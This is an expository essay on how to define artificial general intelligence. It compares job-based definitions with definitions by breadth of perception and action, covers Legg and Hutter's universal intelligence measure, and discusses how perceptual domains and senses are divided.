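# Defining artificial general intelligence by breadth of perception and action, and the objections

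## What a definition of artificial general intelligence is for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose competence extends beyond one kind of problem. Researchers contrast it with a narrow system, such as a chess engine, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. They agree on little beyond that contrast. Task-performance definitions call a system general when it does a stated share of human tasks or jobs at a stated level. Breadth definitions call a system general when it can competently perceive and act in several perceptual domains (language, vision, sound or movement), regardless of its score on any list of tasks.

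### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races that considers what would happen to the military balance if factories and armies could run without people. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. Gubrud focused on whether they could replace people because people tire, make mistakes and resist orders, which limits how fast a state can arm.

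The researchers who made the term popular did not know about this paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with the working title "Real AI". They thought the title was too controversial, so he wrote to friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for a similar idea. But that term implied that other AI was weak, which is an odd way to describe a program that beats grandmasters, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

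*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs for specific work such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. Goertzel and Pennachin defined an AGI, loosely by their own admission, as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solves varied, complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. They preferred "AGI" to "human-level intelligence" because human skill varies so much between tasks that the human level is hard to locate, and even harder to apply to a machine that works quite differently.

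*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) draws the contrast more sharply. Its examples of narrow systems are IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Neither could apply its skill to other tasks. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, which Adams and colleagues liken to operating on a person's brain whenever that person meets a new sort of task. They therefore count a system as general only if it can adapt to new tasks itself, without engineers reprogramming it.

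### A chess engine, a chatbot and a mouse

A few terms recur in almost every definition. A chess engine, a text-only chatbot, and a mouse show how these terms differ.

A task is a specified piece of work with a measure of success. Winning a game of chess is a task, and so is summarising a contract if someone has specified what a good summary contains. An environment is whatever an agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from. The chess engine's environment is a board and an opponent. It observes positions, makes moves and receives the result of the game as its reward. The chatbot's environment is an exchange of text with its users. The mouse's environment is a barn with grain, cats and other mice. Nobody has written a list of tasks for the mouse, but food and injury serve roughly as rewards.

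A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or joint movements. The chatbot has one modality, while the mouse sees, hears, smells, feels with its whiskers and moves its whole body in response.

A domain is a field of perception and action within which one can judge competence, but people dispute where one domain ends and the next begins. For example, a chatbot can discuss tax law, write a sonnet and debug a computer program. It covers dozens of domains if we count them by subject, but only one if we count by modality.

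Generality is the range of problems a system can handle, and capability is how difficult those problems are. The engine is very capable at chess but has almost no generality. The mouse will never learn chess, but it finds food, builds nests, remembers routes and avoids predators, often in places it has not seen before, so it has low capability and a fair amount of generality. Goertzel makes the same distinction between the generality of an intelligence and its degree, and adds that real systems are more or less general but never totally so. We can't say whether the chatbot is more general than the mouse until we decide what to count.

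### Definitions by jobs and paid work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample list of 22 jobs, taken from a public database called America's Job Bank, includes roofer's helper, financial examiner, dishwasher, geographer, and marriage and family counselor. He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and his reply was to ask what they thought human-level AI meant.

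Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's aim as a practical goal because they considered human intelligence too varied for any comprehensive, fine-grained measure. They also quote Nilsson rejecting the shortcut of writing a special-purpose program for each job. He wanted a system with built-in abilities, extensive but kept to a minimum, that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. The score alone does not ensure this, because twenty-two separate programs, one for each entry on the list, would earn the same full mark as a single system that had learned to do everything on it.

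The most influential definition of this family is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson asked for acceptable work, whereas OpenAI asks for better work than people do, though only across most of the valuable kinds. The definition matters in the charter because OpenAI promises there to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Judging whether a project has reached that trigger requires a definition of AGI, and the company's wording has varied. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission without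 defining the term.

Definitions of this kind have an advantage because people can observe work and put a price on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses a definition that is close to OpenAI's and emphasises measurable performance.

An economic definition of AGI depends on a list of important tasks, and the list changes over time. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) first builds the most defensible economic definition he can: a system that does about 90 percent of economically important non-physical tasks from minimal instruction, and competes with an average professional on speed, cost and quality. He then objects that which tasks are important depends on the economy and technology of the day. Monks once copied manuscripts by hand, and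 typesetting was a trade until desktop publishing. Machines took over such work and people found other things to do, so Togelius argues that, read literally, the definition implies civilisation has already reached AGI several times. That goes too far, since no single machine ever took over 90 percent of the valuable tasks of its time, but the changing list is still a problem. If the list is frozen at January 2025, the term means something else a year later. If it includes every task that may become valuable in future, nobody can judge whether a system qualifies without waiting decades. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in work for the OECD in 2021, notes a related problem: a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did before, so a comparison with human abilities may be a poor guide to how useful the machine will be.

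Job counts also mix generality with skill, so a low score does not show which of the two a system lacks. Suppose that, from a list of 100 jobs, one system does 50 superbly and cannot begin the rest, while another can attempt all 100 but falls just short of acceptable work in each. Nilsson's fraction gives the first system 50 percent and the second zero, though the second has the wider range.

A five-year-old, a mouse and the chess engine all score zero on Nilsson's employment test, because none of them can do any of the jobs on his list. Yet Adams and colleagues, who took over Nilsson's goal, complain that Deep Blue and Watson lack the common sense of a typical five-year-old. They also base their path to AGI on the stages of child development, beginning with an infant's reaching, grasping and crawling. They evidently see something in a small child that the employment test does not measure.

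Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of artificial general intelligence involve value judgments. Defining it by economic value implies that other kinds of work matter less, and leaving out physical tasks ranks the mental above the physical. They think people should make such choices openly and may reasonably dispute them, but they do not regard the choices as errors. Breadth definitions are open to the same objection, because somebody has to choose the domains.

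A breadth definition avoids the trouble with job lists by not using one. Other approaches avoid it differently. Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical measure scores an agent across all computable environments, and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades performance and generality separately.

### Three demands on a definition

Any of these proposals should classify the clear cases correctly, counting an ordinary adult as general and a chess engine as not. The popular formula "can perform any intellectual task that a human can" fails this test. It excludes every human being, since no one person can do everything that people can do between them. Applied to humanity as a whole, the formula would require a machine to far exceed any individual, so it would no longer separate a general system from a superhuman one. The mouse and the chatbot are not clear cases, so a definition can classify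 them either way as long as it gives a reason.

A definition should also be testable, so that someone other than its author can check whether a system meets it and get the same answer. Adams and colleagues ask researchers to specify the agent, its tasks and its environment, because otherwise they may produce a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat or compare. Some proposals give little indication of how to test for AGI. Togelius reports that the physicist David Deutsch thinks a true AGI can create explanatory knowledge and can be disobedient, but it is not obvious how to test for either.

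Finally, the verdict should match what people want to know, which varies. Gubrud asked whether a state could arm itself without human labour, and Nilsson asked whether machines could learn paid work. Someone interested in minds may care more about whether a machine can adapt as flexibly as a mouse. A single definition is unlikely to serve all of them. This requirement can also conflict with testability. School and professional examinations are easy to run, but their designers meant them to distinguish between people, and Davis warns that they assume a test taker with the basic features of human intelligence. A machine may pass without having the abilities that the same mark would indicate in a person.

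When people leave AGI undefined, they mistake arguments about words for arguments about the future. Two people can expect the same systems, on the same dates, with the same effects on work and safety, and still disagree about whether AGI is already here or will never come. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Progress since then has made both dates look outdated, but the 69-year gap shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition, since a layperson might call either one AGI. Framing the same definition differently also moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same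 organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### The proposal to drop the term

Togelius concludes that people should stop talking about AGI, because the term lets them avoid saying which capabilities they mean and suggests a single thing that arrives on a single day. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, reached a similar view in 2026 by considering the term's history. A loose term was clear enough when every existing system was narrow. Progress has since been uneven, and today's best systems meet some definitions but fall well short of others. If progress had been even, one machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner would rather have speakers name the milestone they mean, such as fully automated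 AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

One reply is that a vague term can still be useful. Toner grants that love, justice and freedom are all fuzzy terms, yet they work as long as the listener grasps the direction. The article *General intelligence* defends the idea of generality similarly. It accepts that no intelligence is perfectly general and that there may well be a continuum of systems that solve more and more problems, but argues that this does not rule out a remarkable difference between humans and chimpanzees, which can learn a far smaller variety of domains.

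That is a good answer to anyone who thinks generality is an empty notion, but a weaker one to Toner, who complains that people use one word for different things without noticing. Addressing her complaint requires a fuller statement of which domains count, how well the system must perform in each, and how much time and computation it may use. Someone who dislikes the label "AGI" could accept such a statement without using the label.

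## Stating a definition by breadth of perception and action

The main argument for a breadth definition relies on the distinction between generality and capability, which supporters of the definition call intelligence. Someone with a PhD can solve harder problems than a five-year-old, but calling the adult more general would be odd, since both see, talk, walk, handle objects and learn new skills. Supporters extend this comparison to the mouse.

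### The argument from the mouse

Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. An agent can gain intelligence without gaining generality. Engineers who enlarge a Go program get a stronger Go player that still only plays Go.
2. Mouse and human brains have much the same layout and differ mainly in size. Humans are therefore far more intelligent than mice but hardly more general.
3. Since humans are general, mice are too, and so are most other animals.
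4. Animals share something that Go programs and text-only chatbots lack. They predict what they will see, hear and feel next, respond with movements in real time, and learn when a prediction turns out wrong.
5. Perceiving and acting in the physical world is therefore what makes an agent general. A machine that did it as well as a mouse would be an AGI, though a rather dim one.

Evolution gives the argument some support. For hundreds of millions of years animals had to survive in varied, noisy surroundings and compete with one another, which should have eliminated those that could do only one thing. This reasoning is more convincing for senses and movement than for behaviour as a whole, since a koala has eyes, ears and four good limbs but eats almost only eucalyptus.

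People who make this argument often also predict that an artificial mouse would scale up quickly to human intelligence and beyond, while language models would level off once they wrote as well as the people they imitate. This forecast is separate from the definition, and the part about language models has held up poorly. Language models have kept improving, partly because developers now also train them by rewarding correct answers.

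### Where the argument holds

Intelligence and generality can't be fully independent, because an agent that fails at everything has no generality either. A chicken would probably do worse with a Rubik's cube than a robot arm that turns the faces at random, and if we count every conceivable task, the chicken scores close to zero. A defender can count only the tasks animals usually face, such as finding food and a safe place to sleep, and the chicken then does well. But a Go program also does well on the tasks Go programs usually face, so the restriction only helps if someone drew up the list of tasks or domains without looking at what the agent is good at.

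A more careful version treats generality as evenness across kinds of problem. Any agent with limited resources starts to fail when problems get hard enough, so we can ask whether it does so at about the same difficulty in every kind. The five-year-old starts to fail on easier problems than the PhD holder does, but both fail fairly evenly, so they are about equally general. The Go program can solve very hard problems of one kind and almost none of any other. This version makes sense of the comparison between the child and the adult, but someone still has to choose which kinds of problem to compare.

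AI systems may be harder to place than children and mice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that intelligence varies along a single dimension. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in combinations that we do not see in people. We can say that one person is more intelligent than another but no more general. For a system with such an uneven profile, it may be unclear what "more intelligent" would mean.

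There is also a practical reason to measure generality on its own. Tests of abstract pattern-finding, such as the ARC puzzles and others modelled on the Raven matrices used in IQ testing, are supposed to measure the intelligence of language models. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that the scores do not predict how well a model answers questions, summarises or writes code. They prefer to assess generality directly, as breadth and reliability over many tasks. Like the mouse argument, their proposal does not treat generality as a by-product of intelligence. However, it counts tasks, so it belongs with the task-performance definitions and shares the problem of choosing and updating a list of tasks.

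### Whether a mouse is as general as a person

The claim that humans are hardly more general than mice depends on size and structure having separate effects. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* that a mouse brain has around 70 million neurons and a human brain over 86 billion, more than a thousand times as many. They also report that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. The two models have much the same design, so by the mouse argument GPT-3 is more intelligent than GPT-2 and no more general. But Zhao and colleagues expect larger models to get better at learning new skills from a few examples. If size helps a system learn new skills, it can widen the range of things the system does. In that case, a similar layout does not show that two brains are equally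 general.

Culture is another difficulty. Humans pass knowledge on through language and build on it over generations, so a person can learn algebra or drive a car although no remote ancestor did either. If building on knowledge this way requires a minimum level of intelligence, a species that crosses the threshold gains a lot of generality at once. A defender of the mouse argument should probably concede this.

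*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* makes a more ambitious case for a real gap between humans and other animals. It argues that if humans were no more general than other animals, we would expect octopuses, for example, to often benefit themselves by steps we cannot make sense of. Instead, people can always work out what an animal is doing and why it succeeds, so human cognition seems different in kind. The argument is good evidence that humans can understand an unusually wide range of things, but understanding is only part of competence. A biologist can explain how a bat hunts by echo and still be unable to catch a moth in the dark. The gap between humans and other animals is smaller if we count what an agent can perceive and do than if we count what it can comprehend.

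Some researchers doubt that animals have general intelligence, in the sense of a common factor behind performance on many different tests. Huber (2017), in *Where is the evidence for general intelligence in nonhuman animals?*, finds no support for it so far in rigorous tests suited to the species, whether they compare individuals or whole species. A mouse could lack such a factor and still see, hear and climb competently, so Huber's doubts don't count against the mouse's breadth. They do give some reason to doubt that one general mechanism produces that breadth.

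### From having a body to being general

The argument is weakest where it infers what makes animals general from what they share. Suppose an engineer connects a chess engine to a camera and a robot arm. The engine can now perceive a physical board and move physical pieces, but nobody would call it more general. A defender can reply that it sees only the board and moves only chess pieces. That reply is fair, but it means that contact with the physical world is not enough and that the variety of perception and action matters.

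The definition also has trouble with cases where someone can perceive or do less without being less intelligent. A person who loses both legs can achieve fewer goals in fewer places, but few people would call them less intelligent. Suppose someone in a dark room helps a stranger with a complicated problem through a text screen, with an occasional photograph, and every hour forgets everything but a rough summary. They would make plenty of mistakes, but their mind would not have become narrower. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes a similar distinction in response to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in 1979 that genuine intelligence requires a body. The paper considers AI agents assembled from several modules, assumes that they have perception and motor abilities like ours, and treats intelligence separately.

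One can answer that a breadth definition classifies whole systems as they stand, including their sensors and limbs. A chatbot without a camera doesn't see, even if it could with one. This makes the definition consistent, but it also means the definition measures something other than the quality of a mind. The mouse argument gives a good reason to measure range separately from difficulty, and it shows that a fairly weak system could count as general. It doesn't prove that senses and movements are the right range to measure, so anyone who adopts a breadth definition has to make that choice.

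### The real-world domain

Supporters of the mouse argument sometimes say that animals are general because they have a "real-world domain". The phrase has a more demanding meaning in *Real-world domain*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. The article defines a domain as a class of problems, such as recognising faces, playing chess or driving a car, each with characteristic ways of acting. A driving program, for example, steers, accelerates and brakes. The real-world domain is the "superdomain" that contains all of reality, so an agent in it can use any means that works. It could get across town by earning a salary and paying for a taxi.

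Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates this breadth with a game of chess. A player could choose moves that exploit the opponent's psychology, offer candy as a bribe, switch pieces while nobody was looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seemed to have cheated. A chess engine can't consider any of this because its only options are legal moves.

Arbital also distinguishes the real-world domain from domains that are merely realistic. Driving a car is realistic because everything happens continuously and in real time, sensors are imperfect, a deer may run into the road, and a tyre may burst. A robotic driver can cope with all of that and still act only through the steering wheel and pedals. It would be acting in the real-world domain if, instead of driving, it ran a hedge fund and hired a human driver with the profits.

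A mouse is closer to the robotic driver than to the hedge-fund manager. It handles noise, surprise and real time very well, which the mouse argument stresses, but it doesn't deal with a cat by arranging for someone to remove it. So a supporter of the argument who says that mice have a real-world domain means what Arbital calls a realistic domain. The mouse argument also holds that acting in the world makes an agent general, whereas in Arbital's article the ability to learn new domains comes first and would lead to acting through many kinds of real-world options.

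A text-only chatbot with an email account and some money could hire a driver, order parts and persuade people to assemble them. It would have very wide options in the world but only one modality, so an agent can have broad options even when its senses are narrow. A breadth definition measures the breadth of the senses, but someone worried about what an AI system could bring about may care more about the breadth of its options.

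Arbital's discussion of general intelligence also supports the case for breadth by distinguishing "general" from "human-level". We associate the two because humans are our only clear example of a species that learns such a wide variety of domains. But evolution also gave people special adaptations for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A mind without them might be weaker than a human overall and still learn about as widely, so a definition should leave room for general systems that perform below the human level. However, the same discussion treats even chimpanzees as much less general than humans, so it gives little support for counting a mouse as general.

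### Several modalities as a criterion or as a route

Multimodal learning means training a model on more than one modality, usually text and images. Researchers who connect it with AGI may see multiple modalities either as a requirement for AGI or as a way to build it. On the first view, a text-only system is not an AGI however well it performs. On the second, training on images and sound may be the best way to build an AGI, but a text-only system could still qualify.

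Zhao and colleagues come closest to making multimodality a criterion. They list it among the characteristics of AGI and call it crucial that such a system can learn from various modalities and use that knowledge on tasks in any of them. It should be able to answer a written question with something it learned from pictures, or use something it read in a visual task, because a dog is the same thing whether it appears as a word or an image. This is stricter than requiring several kinds of input. A system that combined separate text and image models would cover both modalities, but neither model could use what the other had learned.

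The paper applies a less strict standard when it judges an actual system. It suggests that OpenAI's GPT-4 could count as an early, incomplete AGI, and the breadth it describes is mostly GPT-4's skill in literature, medicine, law, mathematics and programming. A text-only model could cover all of those subjects. The paper also introduces AGI as the attempt to build machines that can do any intellectual task humans can do, so it contains at least two standards, and a system might meet one without meeting another.

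*Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2023), a paper about networks of connected devices, describes AGI by a list of capabilities. The list includes perception (sight, hearing, touch and the ability to combine them), actuation (handling objects, using tools and navigating), memory and learning. The paper requires "more than one" of the capabilities. Read literally, this would admit a program that remembers and learns but never perceives or moves anything. Specifying how many capabilities a system needs is not enough if some are far more important than others.

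The word "perception" can also be misleading. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) includes perception among the high-level tasks that an AGI must be able to perform, but its explanation of perception includes understanding context and a degree of self-awareness, neither of which involves a particular sense. A chatbot could arguably perceive in that sense. The survey is consistent with the mouse argument on another point, since it describes AGI as limited in scope but adaptive, like the intelligence of higher animals.

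By contrast, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model*, present combining several modalities as a route to AGI. They give three features of AGI: it matches or exceeds people across a broad class of cognitive tasks, it handles problems its creators did not anticipate, and it transfers what it learns from one context to another. Perception appears only as an example of a cognitive task. They chose images and text for their model because people mostly learn and communicate through a mixture of the two, and because some neurons in the human brain respond to the same object whether a person sees its picture or reads or hears its name.

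Their model, BriVL, learned from about 650 million pairs of images and texts collected from Chinese websites. One part of the model turned each image into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each text. Training brought the lists for matching pairs closer together and pushed the others apart. The image and text in a pair were often only loosely related, such as a photograph of friends with the caption "What a nice day!", and the researchers think this helped the model learn more abstract connections. They then tested it on tasks that included classifying news stories and aerial scenes, finding images that fit a text, and answering questions about pictures. They conclude that this kind of training can be "a giant stride towards AGI". The results are reasonable evidence that knowledge from paired images and text carries over to several tasks. But BriVL used only two modalities and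 did not act on an environment in any of these tests, so it would be a poor example of breadth of perception and action.

*Towards AGI in Computer Vision* (2023) defines AGI as a system that learns one general function, a = π(s), where s is what the system observes and a is what it does. Either can be text, an image, speech or video, and adding a modality means allowing another kind of s or a. The paper also warns that, without further constraints, a definition of AGI may not distinguish a general algorithm from a collection of algorithms built for separate purposes. This problem arises in practice with Gato, DeepMind's multi-task network.

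In *AGI is Not Multimodal*, Spiegel criticises the practice of optimising large modular networks for an array of modalities, and calls the result a patchwork that looks general. Spiegel expects this strategy to fail in the near term to produce human-level AGI, which would include planning movements and coordinating with other people. Spiegel proposes starting with a body that interacts with its environment and letting the processing of separate modalities emerge from that interaction. This is close to the mouse argument, and it is a serious objection to any definition that simply counts types of input. A breadth definition can address part of the objection by requiring a system to act in each domain as well as perceive.

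### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

A definition can also state breadth without mentioning any senses. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they ruled out any definition limited to a particular set of senses, environments or goals. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) recounts that they reviewed about 70 informal definitions and settled on one that equates intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter express goals as rewards because dogs and many programs can't follow spoken instructions about their goals.

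*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) sets out the formula in full. In plain notation it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.

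The factor 2^(−K) is a weight. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a companion paper by Legg and Hutter, explains why they needed one. There are infinitely many environments, with no limit on their complexity, so an average cannot count them all equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Each extra bit in the program halves the weight.

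An example with three environments shows how much difference this makes. Their shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic simple. A specialist earns a perfect score in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns nothing in the simplest and 0.9 in each of the others.

| Length of program, K | Weight, 2^(−K) | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
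|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.029 |

The specialist scores more than four times as much as the generalist, even though the generalist does well in twice as many environments. An agent would need perfect scores in 128 different 10-bit environments to equal the specialist's result in one 3-bit environment. Breadth in this sense is therefore very different from a count of domains. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that the simplest problems receive a very high weight, and reports a recurring criticism that Legg and Hutter choose environments with a probability distribution when they should have used a measure of difficulty.

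The full formula favors specialists less than the example suggests. The weights of all the environments sum to at most 1, so the specialist stays at 0.125 while an agent that can learn gains small amounts from countless other environments. A score close to the maximum would require very wide competence, but a modest score could come from a few simple environments or from many complicated ones. Describing the barn where a mouse lives presumably takes a far longer program than describing noughts and crosses, so the mouse would get little credit for managing there.

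The weights also depend on the programming language. K is the length of the shortest program for a particular reference machine, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial". Suppose another language swaps the K values of the 3-bit and 10-bit environments. The specialist's score falls to about 0.001 and the generalist's rises to about 0.14, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a list of senses, but somebody still has to choose a language, and that choice is harder for outsiders to see and dispute.

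No one can run the measure as a test, either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* calls it a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and no computer can run the ideal agent that would score highest. A shorter list of domains covers less than the formula, which includes all possible environments, but an examiner could use it to test agents.

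### A working definition

The following definition keeps the parts of these proposals that an outsider could check:

*A system is general if, within resource limit R, it reaches the required level of performance in at least k of the domains on list D. In each of those domains it must both perceive and act, and the same system must do the work throughout, without engineers reprogramming it from one domain to the next.*

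Let p(S, d, R) be the performance of system S in domain d within resource limit R, and let t(d) be the level required there. S is general if p(S, d, R) ≥ t(d) for at least k of the domains d in D. Every domain counts equally, unlike the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum, and a high score in one domain cannot offset failure in another. Intelligence counts only toward meeting t(d), so intelligence beyond that level does not affect whether S is general.

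The definition has four free choices:

- D, the domains. Someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins, and which belong on the list. Legg and Hutter point out that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a list drawn up by humans for human senses may underrate them.
- k, the number required. If k equals the length of the list, every domain is compulsory. A smaller k lets a system make up for a missing domain with another.
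- t(d), the level of performance in each domain. It might be enough to get by in ordinary surroundings, or the system might have to match an average adult or the best specialist.
- R, the resources. These include time, computation, memory, data and money, and the limit may cover training as well as the test.

Suppose D is language, vision, sound and movement, k is three, and t(d) is the level needed to get by in familiar surroundings with the system's usual resources. An ordinary adult passes in all four domains, the text-only chatbot in one, and the chess engine in none. The mouse passes in three and so counts as general, as its defenders wanted. If we raise t(d) to the level of an average adult, the mouse fails, although its senses and body haven't changed.

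## Deciding what counts as a separate domain

The number of domains a system covers depends on how we divide them, and several divisions are defensible. If the definition requires three domains (k = 3), the same machine can pass under one division and fail under another.

### One system, counted four ways

Imagine a system that does five jobs and always answers in text:

- It reads typed text.
- It reads text in photographs, such as street signs.
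- It names the objects in photographs.
- It transcribes recorded speech.
- It transcribes speech from a spectrogram, a picture that shows how loud each frequency is at each moment.

If we divide by input format, there are three domains. Typed text arrives as characters, recorded speech as audio, and street signs, objects and spectrograms as image files.

Dividing by physical stimulus also gives three groups, but they are different ones. The signs and objects reached a camera as light. The recording and the spectrogram both began as sound, so they belong together, and typed text began as key presses. Even this division requires a decision about which stimulus counts, because if someone prints the spectrogram and photographs it, it reaches the machine as light.

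Subject matter gives two domains. Four of the jobs are about language and one is about objects.

The number of domains counted by internal representation depends on the system's design. Munikoti, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the usual arrangement in *Generalist Multimodal AI*. The system first cuts text into numbered pieces of words, images into patches, and audio into short slices of a spectrogram. An encoder then turns each of these units into a list of numbers, and a further step converts the lists into the form that a central language model uses. Someone who looks at the encoders will probably count three domains (text, images and audio), while someone who looks at the central model will count one. Some designs merge the inputs earlier. ImageBind, for example, learned a single shared representation for six kinds of input, including thermal images and motion-sensor readings,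 and DeepMind's Gato converts even joint movements into the same kind of units as words.

| Way of dividing | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Typed text / signs, objects and spectrograms / recorded speech | 3 |
| Physical stimulus | Typed text / signs and objects / recorded speech and spectrograms | 3 |
| Subject matter | Typed text, signs, recorded speech and spectrograms / objects | 2 |
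| Internal representation | All five together, or as many groups as the design keeps apart | 1 or more |

Two of these methods have obvious faults. Counting domains by internal representation penalises integration, because a system that connects everything it perceives has fewer domains than one that keeps its inputs apart. Counting them by input format rewards variety in file types. Munikoti and colleagues list time series, sensor data and graphs (networks of linked items) as modalities alongside vision and language. A program that monitors a power grid could cover all three without seeing or hearing anything.

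The sample list in the previous section (language, vision, sound and movement) mixes different ways of defining a domain. Vision and sound are kinds of stimulus, language is a subject matter, and movement is a kind of output. A system that reads a street sign could therefore get credit for both vision and language. An examiner who uses such a list needs a rule that assigns each task to only one domain.

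### How philosophers tell the senses apart

Philosophers have the same problem with the human senses. The traditional count is five, but people also sense temperature, pain, balance and the position of their limbs. Whether these are parts of touch or senses of their own depends on what distinguishes one sense from another. In *Some Remarks About the Senses* (1962), the British philosopher Paul Grice considered four possible criteria:

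- the properties a sense makes us aware of, such as colour or pitch
- the character of the experience, or what it is like to see as opposed to smell
- the physical conditions the sense depends on, such as light or sound waves
- the internal mechanism, meaning the sense organ and its connections to the brain

Grice argued that we can't do without the second. He imagined Martians with two pairs of eyes, both of which respond to light and detect colour, shape and size. If the Martians told us that looking at something blue with the upper pair is completely unlike looking at it with the lower pair, we would be inclined to say that they have two senses, even though both pairs detect the same properties and respond to the same stimulus.

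This criterion is little use for animals, which can't describe their experience, or for machines, which may not have any. Brian Keeley's *Making Sense of the Senses* (2002) therefore leaves experience out. On his account, an animal has a sense if it has an organ, properly connected to its nervous system, that evolved or developed to guide behaviour in response to a particular kind of physical energy. Some fish have an electrical sense by this standard. Humans don't, even though they can tell a charged battery from a flat one by licking it, because the tongue did not evolve for that. Applying Keeley's account to a machine would mean asking what its designers built each part for. A general-purpose network that learned to handle audio, images and text with the same components would be hard to classify.

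Fiona Macpherson's *Taxonomising the Senses* (2011) treats the criteria as dimensions instead of choosing among them. Each actual or possible sense has a position in a space, close to some senses and far from others, and the positions need not fall into a few neat groups. Matthew Nudds (2004) defends the everyday division more modestly, as a useful convention. If you tell me that you saw the burglar and didn't just hear him, I know roughly what else you can tell me about him.

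Nudds's view suits a breadth definition quite well. The division into domains need not follow a boundary in nature if it helps people predict what a system can do. But people want to predict different things, so this defence supports several divisions rather than one.

### A camera that presses on the skin

The criteria can diverge widely in real cases, such as sensory substitution. In 1969, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues reported in *Nature* on a device that connected a television camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair. The points, arranged in a 20-by-20 grid, reproduced the camera's image as a pattern of touch on the sitter's back. With practice, blind people recognised everyday objects such as a telephone or a cup. Those who controlled the camera themselves came to perceive the objects in front of them rather than on their skin.

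Philosophers disagree about whether these people see or feel. John Heil (1983) argued that they see, because the information they use comes from light. Susan Hurley and Alva Noë (2003) argued that the experience is similar to vision because the pattern on the skin changes with the user's movements as a visual image would, for instance by growing as the camera approaches an object. They think this relation between movement and input gives an experience its character. Ned Block replied in the same year that the users still have sensations of touch and have learned to perceive space through them. Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray (2012) rejected both options and compared the skill to reading. Someone who reads braille uses touch, but the ability to read is built on top of touch and isn't a sense in its own right.

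A spectrogram lets a system process sound as an image. A device called the vOICe does the reverse, letting a person hear a camera image. It scans the image from left to right and turns height into pitch and brightness into loudness.

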